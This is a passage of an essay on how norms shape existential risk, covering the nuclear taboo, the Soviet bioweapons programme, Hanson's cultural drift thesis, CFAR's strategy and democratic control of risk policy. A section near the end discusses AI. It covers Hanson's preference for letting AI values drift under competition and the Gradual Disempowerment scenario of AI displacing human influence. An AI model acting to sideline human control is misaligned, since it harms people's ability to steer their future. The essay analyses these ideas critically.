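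None of these wars isolates the effect of the taboo. The 1953 minutes are better evidence, because Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the moral objection to nuclear weapons and still treated it as an obstacle. The taboo seems to have made the weapons politically harder to use when using them had few military drawbacks. It may also have discouraged officials from looking for uses, which would be easy to miss because it would have left few plans in the records.

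The American public appears to have weaker scruples. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking an American ship. The president could continue a ground invasion, which would likely kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or shock Iran into surrendering by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the bomb, and nearly 60% said they would approve if the president used it. When the researchers raised the number of Iranian deaths to two million, about 48% still preferred the bomb.

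About two-thirds preferred the attack on Mashhad when it used conventional bombs and killed the same number of people, so the nuclear weapon itself put off only about one person in nine. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers and Daryl Press found a similarly weak aversion to nuclear weapons. When nuclear and conventional weapons were equally likely to destroy a terrorist laboratory, only about a fifth of Americans preferred the nuclear strike, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work.

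Survey respondents don't have to give the order or live with the result. Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about presidents and their advisers, who may feel the taboo more strongly. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of 26 war games played by American officials and experts during the Cold War, and found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. But if the taboo depends mainly on leaders, the public might not stop a president who didn't share it. The taboo could also change suddenly if a country used one nuclear weapon, won its war and escaped serious punishment, because other governments might then revise what they expected of each other.

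### A ban that a superpower ignored

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, was among those who had pressed for this. Meselson argued that the weapons added little to American power and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons, but had no system of inspection.

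The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe a secret enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the country collapsed. Much of it operated under the cover of Biopreparat, which was supposed to make civilian medicines. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who later moved to the United States, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. If many of his colleagues thought the same, the convention had failed to create even the first of Bicchieri's expectations.

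In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Alibek heard that a worker had removed a clogged filter and left a note, but that nobody had recorded the removal in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid some of their evidence from the KGB, and it later helped to establish the truth.

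The norm against biological weapons didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it made the government hide and deny it. A country can't openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it says it doesn't have, so secrecy reduced the programme's value as a deterrent. But secrecy also made accidents more dangerous, because doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without knowing what had happened.

South Africa and Iraq ran secret programmes too, but most governments seem to have kept to the convention even though nobody inspects them. Cost and military usefulness explain much of this. A government that already has nuclear weapons gains little from a disease that might infect its own troops, and many other governments never wanted biological weapons. The norm probably mattered most to governments that might have been tempted but would have been ashamed to be caught, though it's hard to say how many there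 were.

In the naming game, each player saw immediately whether a partner had followed the convention. A nuclear explosion in a war is also impossible to hide, but a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. People who want to build a norm around dangerous pathogens therefore have to make violations visible as well as shameful, perhaps by protecting people like Abramova and Grinberg.

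### Why Hanson thinks cultural evolution is broken

Campaigners against nuclear and biological weapons chose the norms they wanted to change. Most norms change without a plan, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks this has become dangerous. His index of his writing on the subject, *My Culture Posts*, begins with the essay "Beware Cultural Drift" (April 2024). By cultural drift he means change in a culture's norms that selection doesn't correct and that may therefore become harmful.

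Hanson thinks humans owe their success mainly to copying each other. People vary in what they do, others copy whatever seems to work, and useful habits accumulate without anyone having to understand them. He thinks this still works well for things that one person or company can change alone, which is why technology and business keep improving. But some norms bind everyone in a society, so nobody can easily try an alternative. His example is the ban on paying for human organs, which every country except Iran has. Such norms can improve through selection only if some societies adopt better ones and outlast or outgrow the others.

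In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with Ivan, Hanson compares the process to steering a car. A driver can stay on the road if the road bends slowly, the view is clear and the wheels respond. Similarly, four things determine whether a population of cultures can keep up with its changing circumstances. The table shows how he thinks each has changed, along with the remedies he lists in *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*.

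| Parameter | Around 1700 | Now | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred nations, with elites who share a single culture | Split the world into dozens of insular cultures that still trade |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease destroy weak cultures | Rich, peaceful cultures rarely die | Bring back poverty or war; let capitalism run family life, law and government; let AIs compete at subsistence wages |
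| Speed of environmental change | World economy doubles in about 1,000 years | It doubles in about 20 years | Slow growth until doubling takes 200 years |
| Internal drift | People try to preserve customs | People admire activists who change them | Shame activists; restore the values of successful cultures from before 1700 |

Variety matters because some cultures can survive when others adopt ruinous customs. Suppose a culture has a 5% chance per generation of adopting a custom that will eventually ruin it. A single culture has only a 36% chance of avoiding such customs for 20 generations. Among 1,000 independent cultures, about 360 will do so, and their descendants can replace the rest. Selection pressure determines how soon the failing cultures disappear. If a culture can drift for centuries before it suffers the consequences, it may drift far in a harmful direction.

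Ivan objected that plenty of variety remains, giving the example that religious and conservative people tend to have more children. Hanson replied that even ten distinct cultures would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands. He doesn't count differences in food, clothes or favourite films, because they hardly affect which groups survive. He finds the differences that do count harder to measure, and admits that any total depends on how one weighs them.

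Hanson's account of 1700 is probably too simple. A village might have starved because of a bad harvest or a passing army, whatever its customs were. War and famine select for good norms only to the extent that norms affect who survives, and he gives no estimate of how large that effect was. He is more convincing about the present. Young people who start a movement mostly choose their causes because they find them morally appealing, and they can't easily predict how a new norm will affect their society in a hundred years.

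Cultural variety can also increase existential risk. If one village in 1,000 adopted a foolish marriage custom, its neighbours could learn from the result, but if one country in 1,000 allowed anyone to build a pandemic virus, the other 999 might not survive. People who worry about such weapons therefore want a few norms that hold everywhere, even though Hanson fears mistakes in worldwide norms. Both could be right, as long as the worldwide norms cover only the most dangerous activities and societies remain free to differ on the rest.

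### Falling birth rates

Hanson's main evidence that something has already gone wrong is falling fertility. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and much of the world is now below that. He told Ivan that about half a dozen cultural trends contribute to the fall, including longer education, later marriage and more effort devoted to each child. He thought it suspicious that so many trends lowered fertility, and concluded that the process that should have corrected them had failed.

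The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde offers a different explanation. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026) describes his research with Patrick Norrick, in which they attribute the decline in fertility to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and harder to have a third. The decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, so it isn't peculiar to rich Western ones. If people everywhere are responding to similar pressures, it's less surprising that their customs have moved in the same direction. Hanson could answer that a healthy culture would have found a way to offset those pressures. He may be right about that, but then we can't tell from falling fertility alone whether his account is correct.

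Hanson expects a smaller population to nearly stop innovation. He relies partly on the economist Charles Jones, in whose models new ideas come from people, so a shrinking population produces fewer of them. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year forever, all future research would add up to only 100 years of work at today's level. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson estimated that humanity has a little over half a century's worth of progress left at previous rates.

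*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after the interview, calls this the weakest part of the argument. Jones himself said his results were "not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialized institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. But the essay is right that innovation has been very uneven throughout history. Britain started the Industrial Revolution with far fewer people than China had, so population can't be the only thing that matters.

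Hanson then expects groups that still have large families to take over, as Christians did in the Roman Empire. His examples are the Amish, a traditional Christian group in North America, and the Haredim, strictly Orthodox Jews. He says there are about 400,000 Amish, doubling every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 410 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three, which is a little slower than the "couple" of centuries Hanson suggested. This projection assumes that the Amish keep having large families and keep most of their children in the community. A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* thought that a group growing so large would probably split, and that some of its members would become liberal again.

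### Three levels of remedy

Hanson proposes that reformers could work at three levels. At the lowest, they would find particular trends that have done harm and try to reverse them. He listed 32 candidates from the past few centuries, including longer schooling, more intensive parenting, more complex law and weaker ties between relatives. He then used online polls to ask which trends were likely to be harmful and which would be easy to reverse. Complex law and greater tolerance of mental problems ranked surprisingly high. The polls measure the opinions of Hanson's followers, so they can't establish which trends have actually made societies less likely to last.

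The middle level is to improve the four parameters. When Hanson polled people about the remedies in the table, they thought letting capitalism run everything and splitting up the world were fairly desirable and feasible. They also liked shaming activists and restoring old values, but considered these almost impossible. They ranked AIs competing at subsistence wages lowest overall, which surprised Hanson because people often tell him that AI will fix everything.

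The highest level is to give the whole problem to a better system of government. Hanson favours futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets choose the policies. Suppose a country's goal is to have a million people living in space as soon as possible. When someone proposes a law, traders bet on how soon that will happen if the law passes, and separately on how soon if it doesn't. The country adopts the law if the bets imply an earlier date with it than without it, and bets on the option not chosen are cancelled. Hanson chose goals like this one because a collapse of civilization would delay them, so a government pursuing them would have to prevent one.

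Futarchy would let people address cultural drift without first agreeing on which norms are harmful. But traders would have to predict effects that may take a century to appear, and Hanson acknowledges that after 25 years the system is only now going through small trials. The public would also have to treat its chosen goal as sacred, even when traders predict that an unpopular policy would best achieve it.

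By July 2026, in *the end of culture*, Hanson had settled on replacing accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. He thinks people would have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps starting with companies, which can lose money when their cultures decay. They would also need more competent governments and values that gave more weight to adaptation. He considers the change in values the hardest of the three. As with Maxwell's universities, adopting this approach would require much of the wisdom that people lack.

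### Decline, extinction and what counts as better

Hanson told Ivan that he expects something like the fall of Rome, and that he doesn't think extinction is the main risk. Population, wealth, innovation and tolerance would decline, and another civilization would eventually rise. He also thinks that other dangers are less likely to cause extinction than many people in the field believe. Ivan's first reaction was that Hanson's forecast didn't sound too bad compared with a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century.

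A fall from which humanity recovers is not an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. But Hanson expects the Amish or their successors to become rich, merge into a single culture and decline in turn. Hanson (2026) warned that without new ways to drive adaptation, civilizations may "keep falling and rising indefinitely". If they did, humanity could permanently lose most of its potential without dying out, which would meet the definition. To make that case, Hanson would need to show that every later civilization would fail to solve the problem, and several centuries is a long time to learn from the first failure.

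Another objection is that nothing has gone wrong. The post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. The loss looks bad only to someone who values the liberal culture. Hanson agreed in the comments that this was his concern, and said that Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to save it from the Christians. He added that because today's dominant culture is global, its fall would probably do widespread damage.

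That reply makes his position clearer but also makes it seem less neutral. A person who loves open inquiry has a reason to fear its disappearance, but that reason doesn't come from the theory of cultural evolution. Another commenter offered a better defence. A species that escapes selection accumulates harmful mutations and gradually loses its abilities, and a culture that escapes selection might similarly become worse at achieving whatever its members want. This would worry liberals and the Amish alike, but falling fertility alone doesn't show that it is happening.

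The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous. A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complained that Hanson uses it for a culture that spreads, for a culture whose members have many children, and for an AI that makes a profit. These can conflict, since a rich capitalist culture may spread across the world while its members have few children. None of them is the same as being good. Hanson's list of 32 trends includes the abolition of slavery and the decline of racism and sexism. He asked whether these trends might have made societies less adaptive, but he did not call for reversing them. If slavery did turn out to be adaptive, most people would rather accept some decline than bring it back.

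The nuclear taboo raises the same problem. A country willing to destroy its rivals with nuclear weapons might spread its culture over much of the world if nobody could retaliate. Selection would then favour the norm that most endangers humanity. Hanson wants to direct selection rather than leave it to war, but this would help only if the people directing it cared about more than their own group's success.

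*Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes Hanson's argument as close to circular, because he wants to save parts of his culture that selection would discard but also blames the culture's troubles on its resistance to selection. His answer to Ivan was to choose very few things to save and combine them with habits that help a group survive. People who cared most about open inquiry, for example, might build a community that prized both inquiry and large families. The essay suggests that something like monasteries could also preserve open inquiry, without anyone having to fix cultural evolution as a whole.

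### What advanced AI would change

According to the same essay, Hanson doubted that cheap human-level AI would arrive before innovation collapsed. Progress in AI has made that doubt hard to sustain, and he has become somewhat more hopeful. A falling population need not stop innovation if machines can do the work instead. But AIs trained on human culture might inherit its norms and drift as well, so Hanson reexamined his parameters in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*.

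He expects selection to be much stronger among AIs. Anyone could copy them faster than the economy could grow, so unless governments intervened, their wages would fall until they could barely pay their running costs. Groups with inefficient habits would then fail quickly. He is less sure about variety, since cheap communication would push AIs towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the arrival of AI in different ways. He sees no reason to expect the natural rate of internal drift to be very different for AIs. Circumstances would also change much faster, with the economy perhaps doubling every few months, so selection would have to work faster too.

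In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson explains why politics might also help. Most people refuse to let capitalism run marriage or child-rearing, but they seem more willing to let it run the lives of machines. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs so much that they protect them from competition, or fear AIs so much that they force them to keep human values. He considers forcing human values on AIs a neglected cost of AI safety work. He would prefer people to see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic", and to let AI values change about as much as human values would have changed anyway.

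Under that arrangement, the AIs that competed best would survive, and their interests might have little to do with anyone else's. One of Hanson's readers asked why people would want this, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues develop that worry in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers. If AI fills these roles, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people, and those that keep human workers or officials lose out to those that don't. This could happen without any AI plotting to seize power.

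Hanson's solution to cultural drift could work and still lead to the permanent loss of human influence over the future, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe. The disagreement is partly about values. Hanson told Ivan that he wants something to descend from humanity and continue, and that people should decide which of their traits they would most like AIs to inherit. Someone who cares more about what happens to humans might prefer the future he predicts without AI, in which the Amish inherit the Earth and people are still in charge.

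## Whether everyone must change, or only a few

Hanson worries about the norms of whole civilizations, while the scientists at the Pugwash conferences worked on the arms race by talking to a small number of Soviet colleagues. A reformer with a limited budget has to choose between raising the general level of reasoning and concern, as Yudkowsky hoped to do with his waterline, and influencing the few people whose decisions matter most.

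### The case for a few

Influence over existential risk is very unevenly spread. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems. Suppose a good reasoning course costs $1,000 per person. Teaching everyone alive would cost about $8 trillion, while teaching the 10,000 people with the most influence over the risk would cost $10 million, which one foundation could afford. Assuming the course worked equally well on everyone, the smaller programme would be better value if those 10,000 people had more than 1/800,000 of humanity's influence, and they surely have far more.

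Ideas may also survive better in small groups. If each retelling of an idea preserves 80% of what matters, only about a third is left after five retellings, and people may remember the slogan but not the reasons for it. Members of a small group can question each other and correct misunderstandings. They can establish a norm more easily, since fewer people have to adopt it. However, a small group can preserve a mistake just as well, especially if the people who notice it leave.

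The last argument is that school reform may take too long. A fifteen-year-old who takes a reasoning course today will probably be over 50 before she leads a government. If the greatest danger comes in the next decade or two, the reform will come too late to help the people who have to deal with it. Someone who expects the danger to last for centuries has less reason to hurry.

### CFAR narrows its audience

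In December 2016, CFAR chose to focus on a few people. Its co-founder Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would try to improve thinking "among the relatively small sets of people tackling existential risk". She meant AI researchers and students, effective altruists choosing careers, and enthusiasts who wanted to work out how good thinking works. She expected these people to improve humanity's odds of survival the most per dollar CFAR spent. She also asked readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who reasoned badly.

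Her main argument was that AI safety suffered more from poor collective thinking than from a shortage of supporters. Making AI safe was a research problem, and nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if enough people copied them. CFAR would therefore teach general skills and not its own views on AI. Salamon called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of forecasts. (One reader pointed out that a lower Brier score is better, so nobody should want to boost one.)

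CFAR had never taught the general public on a large scale, and it kept its ordinary workshops, partly because it needed the income. But some supporters disliked the new purpose. A lawyer who had attended one of the first training camps in 2011 made the fullest objection, in the comments on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). If the staff worked and socialized almost entirely with people who worried about AI, the lawyer argued, they would be tempted to find and teach only methods of reasoning that made AI look like the top priority. They would also miss techniques that people with different minds might have invented. And because progress on AI risk is hard to measure, they might never discover that their methods didn't work.

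The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers, but thought that devoting all of its effort to this work instead of half would lose more in ideas than it gained in extra seminars. Another reader answered that full commitment helps people coordinate, because members of a group can make plans that depend on each other if they know they are all dedicated to the same goal. In the comments on the original announcement, someone who cared about AI safety suggested having two organizations, because students at a single one would feel pressure to accept that AI safety was important instead of thinking it through. Salamon promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if the staff thought some of it pointed to the wrong conclusion.

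A commenter on *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* asked for evidence that the people CFAR trained were unusually well placed to help the world, compared with equally intelligent people in other rich countries. The question was fair, because the case for a narrow audience depends on picking the right people.

Another reader doubted that AI experts needed help with their reasoning. The reply was a story Kahneman tells about himself. He and a team of experts were writing a school textbook on judgement, and they guessed that it would take about two years. One of them then remembered that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman had helped discover this error, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The story shows that experts can reason badly about their own projects, but it also suggests that people can know about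 an error and still make it.

Salamon later agreed with some of the critics. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon 2025), she wrote that she had been scared about AI all the time and had judged workshop guests too narrowly, mostly looking for people who might do AI safety work, donate or spread the group's culture. She had been too tired to care about those with unfamiliar skills. The alumni community had also become narrower. Between 2012 and 2020, most donations came from people concerned about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, an AI safety research institute. CFAR therefore had little financial reason to look for other kinds of people. The 2016 decision can't explain all of these problems, since some probably began earlier. In November 2025, CFAR held its first mainline workshop since 2022, and Salamon thought it had avoided these problems.

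The narrow strategy had visible effects. About 1,900 people attended CFAR's longer programmes, and some later worked at MIRI or helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and funds research on AI risk. So a small organization can help build a field. But CFAR never had good evidence that its alumni held more accurate beliefs, and it may have had more effect by recruiting people than by teaching them.

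### The case for the many

Even a leader with excellent judgement needs the public's consent. In the discussion of *Technocracy vs populism*, an essay by the pseudonymous freedomandutility (2021), one reader mentioned a Reuters poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change, but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. A president with extensive CFAR training would still face those voters. Thorstad expects voters to reject governments that are much more patient than the voters themselves.

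It is also hard to know whom to train. Britain has one of the most concentrated routes to power of any large democracy, since most of its prime ministers since 1945 studied at Oxford. But Oxford has produced one only about every six years, and it now admits about 3,300 undergraduates a year, so a course for all of them would reach about one future prime minister for every 20,000 students. Reformers could instead train prime ministers once they took office, but by then they would have little time for it. And sometimes the crucial person isn't a political leader. Before October 1962, no foundation looking for the people most likely to prevent a nuclear war would have chosen Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer credited with stopping the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

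Ordinary people can matter as bystanders too. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, killed three people with homemade bombs over 17 years while the FBI failed to find him. Investigators caught him in 1996 because his brother recognized his ideas in a published manifesto and reported him. A course in ethics would probably not have changed Kaczynski, but his brother stopped him by acting on his conscience. Nobody could have identified the brother in advance, so a programme to produce more people like him would have to reach a great many families.

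### When one person is enough

CFAR's *Mission* compares the best and worst that one person could have done in 1018, 1918 and 2008. The worst has become much worse, and technology that only a government can afford today may later be cheap enough for individuals. This trend is the most serious problem for anyone who hopes to make humanity safe by improving only a few people.

Suppose N people are able to cause a catastrophe with some technology, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, by malice or carelessness. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does it is

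(1−p)^N

This is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. The table starts with an invented p of one in a million, which describes very well-behaved people. It then shows the effect of a programme of moral or epistemic improvement that halves p or cuts it to a tenth.

| People able to do it | p is one in a million | p halved | p cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% safe | 99.95% | 99.99% |
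| 100,000 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 million | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.7% | 37% |

If a thousand people are capable of causing a catastrophe, humanity is fairly safe without any programme to change them. If ten million are, a catastrophe within a year is more likely than not, even with a programme that makes each person ten times less likely to cause one. A 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a year would require making each person a thousand times less likely to cause one, and no experiment in education or persuasion has come close to that.

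Halving p has the same effect as halving N. So if the number of capable people doubles every three years, a programme that halves p gains humanity three years, and one that cuts it to a tenth gains about ten. The extra time could be very valuable if people used it to develop a defence, but a lower p can't keep humanity safe for long if the technology keeps spreading.

The average is also misleading, because the risk may come from a few unusual people. If ten million people had, on average, a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the expected number would be ten a year, assuming humanity survived them. If five were accidents and five were deliberate, a course that eliminated carelessness would halve that number. A course that made kind people kinder might do nothing, because the people who most needed it would be the least likely to enrol, just as they would be the least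 likely to take Savulescu and Persson's drugs.

The calculation may be too gloomy in one respect, since people who can obtain a weapon's ingredients may still be unable to make it work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts to kill large numbers of people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people but came nowhere near threatening humanity. So the number of people capable of using such weapons can be much smaller than the number with access to the knowledge, at least until someone makes the technology easier to use.

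Where only a few people have the power, by the same formula, training those few is the better approach. If each of the nine leaders of nuclear-armed states has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding one for fifty years is about 64%. Halving each leader's probability raises that to 80%. But if leaders serve for six years on average, 75 people will hold those nine jobs over the fifty years, and anyone planning a course now can't know who most of them will be.

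Whether everyone must change, or only a few people, depends on the technology. A programme aimed at a few people makes sense for nuclear launch decisions, and for advanced AI as long as it needs enormous computing power. For a weapon that millions could build, neither a narrow programme nor a broad one is enough by itself, though a broad one could still help by making people more willing to report a dangerous neighbour and to accept restrictions.

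### A small field and everyone's future

Bostrom imagines cheap weapons that he calls "easy nukes". To survive them, he thinks humanity might need constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps through wearable "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones, and police who could intervene before a crime. Some people would accept that to avoid extinction and others would find it intolerable, so somebody has to decide whether to adopt it.

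In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at existential risk research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, objected to how the field was approaching such decisions. They published a later version as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). They argue that the most influential work in the field follows a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three views. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming, or giving way to, enhanced beings. Total utilitarians seek the greatest possible sum of well-being, so they count a larger happy population as better. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

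These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's definition covers a nuclear war that kills everyone. It also covers a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, because humanity would have failed to develop its potential. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put the two in the same category. They cite a survey of philosophers in which fewer than a quarter were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were male.

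Ord tried to leave the question of humanity's potential open. He proposed that humanity should first make itself safe and then take a long time to work out together what kind of future it wants, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know whether they have reached safety until they know what they are protecting. This is a good objection to Ord's plan when the risk is dystopia or stagnation, about which people disagree, but it has little force when the risk is extinction, which nearly everyone wants to avoid. Cremer and Kemp accept that people could agree on avoiding extinction, and they would like researchers to study its risk separately from the question of which futures are good.

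Cremer and Kemp also worry about who has influence. Most of the existential risk field is in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors pay for much of it. Its ideas have reached a British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General. They want a wider range of people in the field, and ordinary citizens to approve the policies it proposes before governments adopt them.

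### Contempt, legitimacy and judgement

People who call the field elitist may mean that its members look down on everyone else, that they have no right to decide for others, or that they make worse judgements than a broader group would. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and a reform that addresses one may not address the others.

Contempt for the public is the weakest charge against a programme that merely starts with influential people. A hospital that teaches its surgeons to wash their hands before it teaches the public isn't insulting the public. CFAR argued that the experts themselves reasoned badly. Still, Salamon (2025) admits that CFAR tried to do something "to" its guests and presented itself as having more authority than it deserved. A course can avoid this if the teachers expect to learn from their students.

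Legitimacy depends on who has the right to decide, so a group can be correct and still lack it. When Cremer and Kemp released their paper, one critic asked whether their complaint would also condemn the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors are mostly highly educated and probably more environmentalist than the average voter. Defenders of the paper replied that the IPCC draws on many countries and disciplines and works by consensus. A better answer is that the IPCC reports what would happen at different levels of warming, and governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. Governments also chose the goal of holding warming well below 2°C, in the Paris Agreement of 2015. A panel on existential risk could have the same kind of legitimacy if it estimated dangers and left elected governments to decide which ones to accept, but it would lose that legitimacy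 if its members also decided what purpose humanity's future should serve.

The critic also pointed out that majorities have often been wrong about morality, and that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were right to oppose them. But Bentham and Mill still had to persuade people. Another reader cited William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, as a case where the experts were better than the public. This is a poor example, because nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the trade in 1792, 15 years before Parliament abolished it.

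Whether a broader group would judge better is an empirical question. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which showed that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually stronger but similar thinkers. Cremer and Kemp also point out that democracies avoid famines and fight fewer wars, and that the public has little appetite for using nuclear weapons. That last claim is doubtful, since more than half of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey preferred to drop one on an Iranian city.

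In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons are much less confident in voters. They start with a thought experiment by John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. Rawls thought these people would insist on equal political rights. Porter and Gibbons reply that they would also want rules that kept them alive, and would want earlier generations to have followed those rules too. Voters know little about politics, have little incentive to reason well about it, and reward politicians for quick results, so it is doubtful that democracy always minimizes existential risk. Porter and Gibbons think this is some reason to allow experiments with other liberal systems.

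Porter and Gibbons answer the usual defences of democracy. Condorcet's jury theorem supports democracy only if voters are more likely than not to be right, and the right policy on existential risk is seldom on the ballot. Diverse groups do better only if their members reach some minimum level of competence. Democracies outperform today's dictatorships, but nobody has tried every alternative to both. Porter and Gibbons also argue that unequal political power need not be insulting. Judges who can strike down laws have more power than other citizens, but few people think this means other citizens matter less.

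Their conclusion is modest, perhaps too modest to be very useful. They don't claim to know of a better system, or even that democracy does worse than the alternatives, and it would be very surprising if any system always minimized the risk. The experiments could also be dangerous. If only people who passed a test could vote, whoever wrote the test would have great power over who governed, and the people it excluded might be unable to vote to end the experiment. If the result were a permanent tyranny, the experiment would itself be an existential catastrophe. Their argument also gives no special authority to the people who now study existential risk, who weren't selected for their ability to govern.

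freedomandutility suggests a rule of thumb. Policy-makers should give public opinion more weight when facts and values are very uncertain, because a wider range of views protects against one group's mistakes. They should give experts more weight when a wrong choice would be much worse than the right one. Unfortunately, existential risk has both features. freedomandutility therefore proposes that experts try to convince the public instead of lobbying officials directly, since the choice between the two matters less once they agree. This would be slow, but it would also expose the experts' arguments to people with no reason to flatter them.

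That exposure matters because a small field can easily discourage criticism. Cremer and Kemp reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop them from publishing, mostly for fear of offending the field's funders. They didn't know whether the fear was justified. William MacAskill, a leading longtermist philosopher, publicly offered in response to help fund critical work. The offer was generous, but critics who depend on the goodwill of the people they criticize are still in a weak position.

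### Letting a random few decide

Citizens' assemblies combine features of both strategies. Organizers choose perhaps 100 people by lottery, adjust the selection so the group resembles the population, and pay for several weekends of expert evidence and discussion. The members then vote on recommendations. Only a few people have to study the subject, but they are not an elite, because anyone could have been invited.

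Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 is one of the best-known examples. Its 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion, which had divided the country for decades. Of those voting, 64% recommended legalizing abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, but the result suggests that the members' views had not moved far from the public's.

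Assemblies on climate change come closer to existential risk. In 2020, 80% of the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK supported taxes that rise as people fly more often and further. That looks very different from the poll in which most Americans refused to pay $100. The assembly was in a different country and considered a different question, and its members weren't voting on their own next tax bill. But the result is some evidence that people will accept costs once they have had time to consider what the money is for.

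Governments can ignore the results, and Porter and Gibbons note that such bodies usually have only advisory powers. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". He immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many of the others. The members later rated the government's response at about 3 out of 10 on average.

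An assembly would be well suited to a question such as whether a country should allow research that makes viruses more contagious. Virologists could estimate the chance of an accident and the value of the vaccines that might result, and the members could decide whether the benefit was worth the risk. The members would still depend on the experts, so the organizers would need to include experts who disagree with one another.

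Representing the whole world would be harder. A random group of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including no one from a community that makes up 1% of humanity, or roughly 80 million people. A Global Assembly of 100 people met online in 2021 to discuss the climate, but no government had to act on its conclusions.

One of Cremer and Kemp's critics predicted that funding for work on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war would fall if a representative assembly controlled the money philanthropists now spend on the long-term future. Another reader replied that this would be a problem only if the current spending was right. A foundation could find out by giving an assembly control of 1% of its budget and having its staff present their best case for the current spending. If the members still preferred to spend the money on something else, they could explain which part of the case had failed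 to convince them.

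## Compared with institutions and technical safeguards

Reformers have to show that influencing people is a better use of money than vaccines, treaties or research on AI safety. People usually make this comparison in terms from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), which places projects on a spectrum from broad to targeted. Better education for talented young people is near the broad end, because its benefits come from ripple effects that nobody can foresee. Stopping an asteroid is at the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between. Beckstead thought nobody knew which part of the spectrum did the most good, and that hardly anyone was trying to find out.

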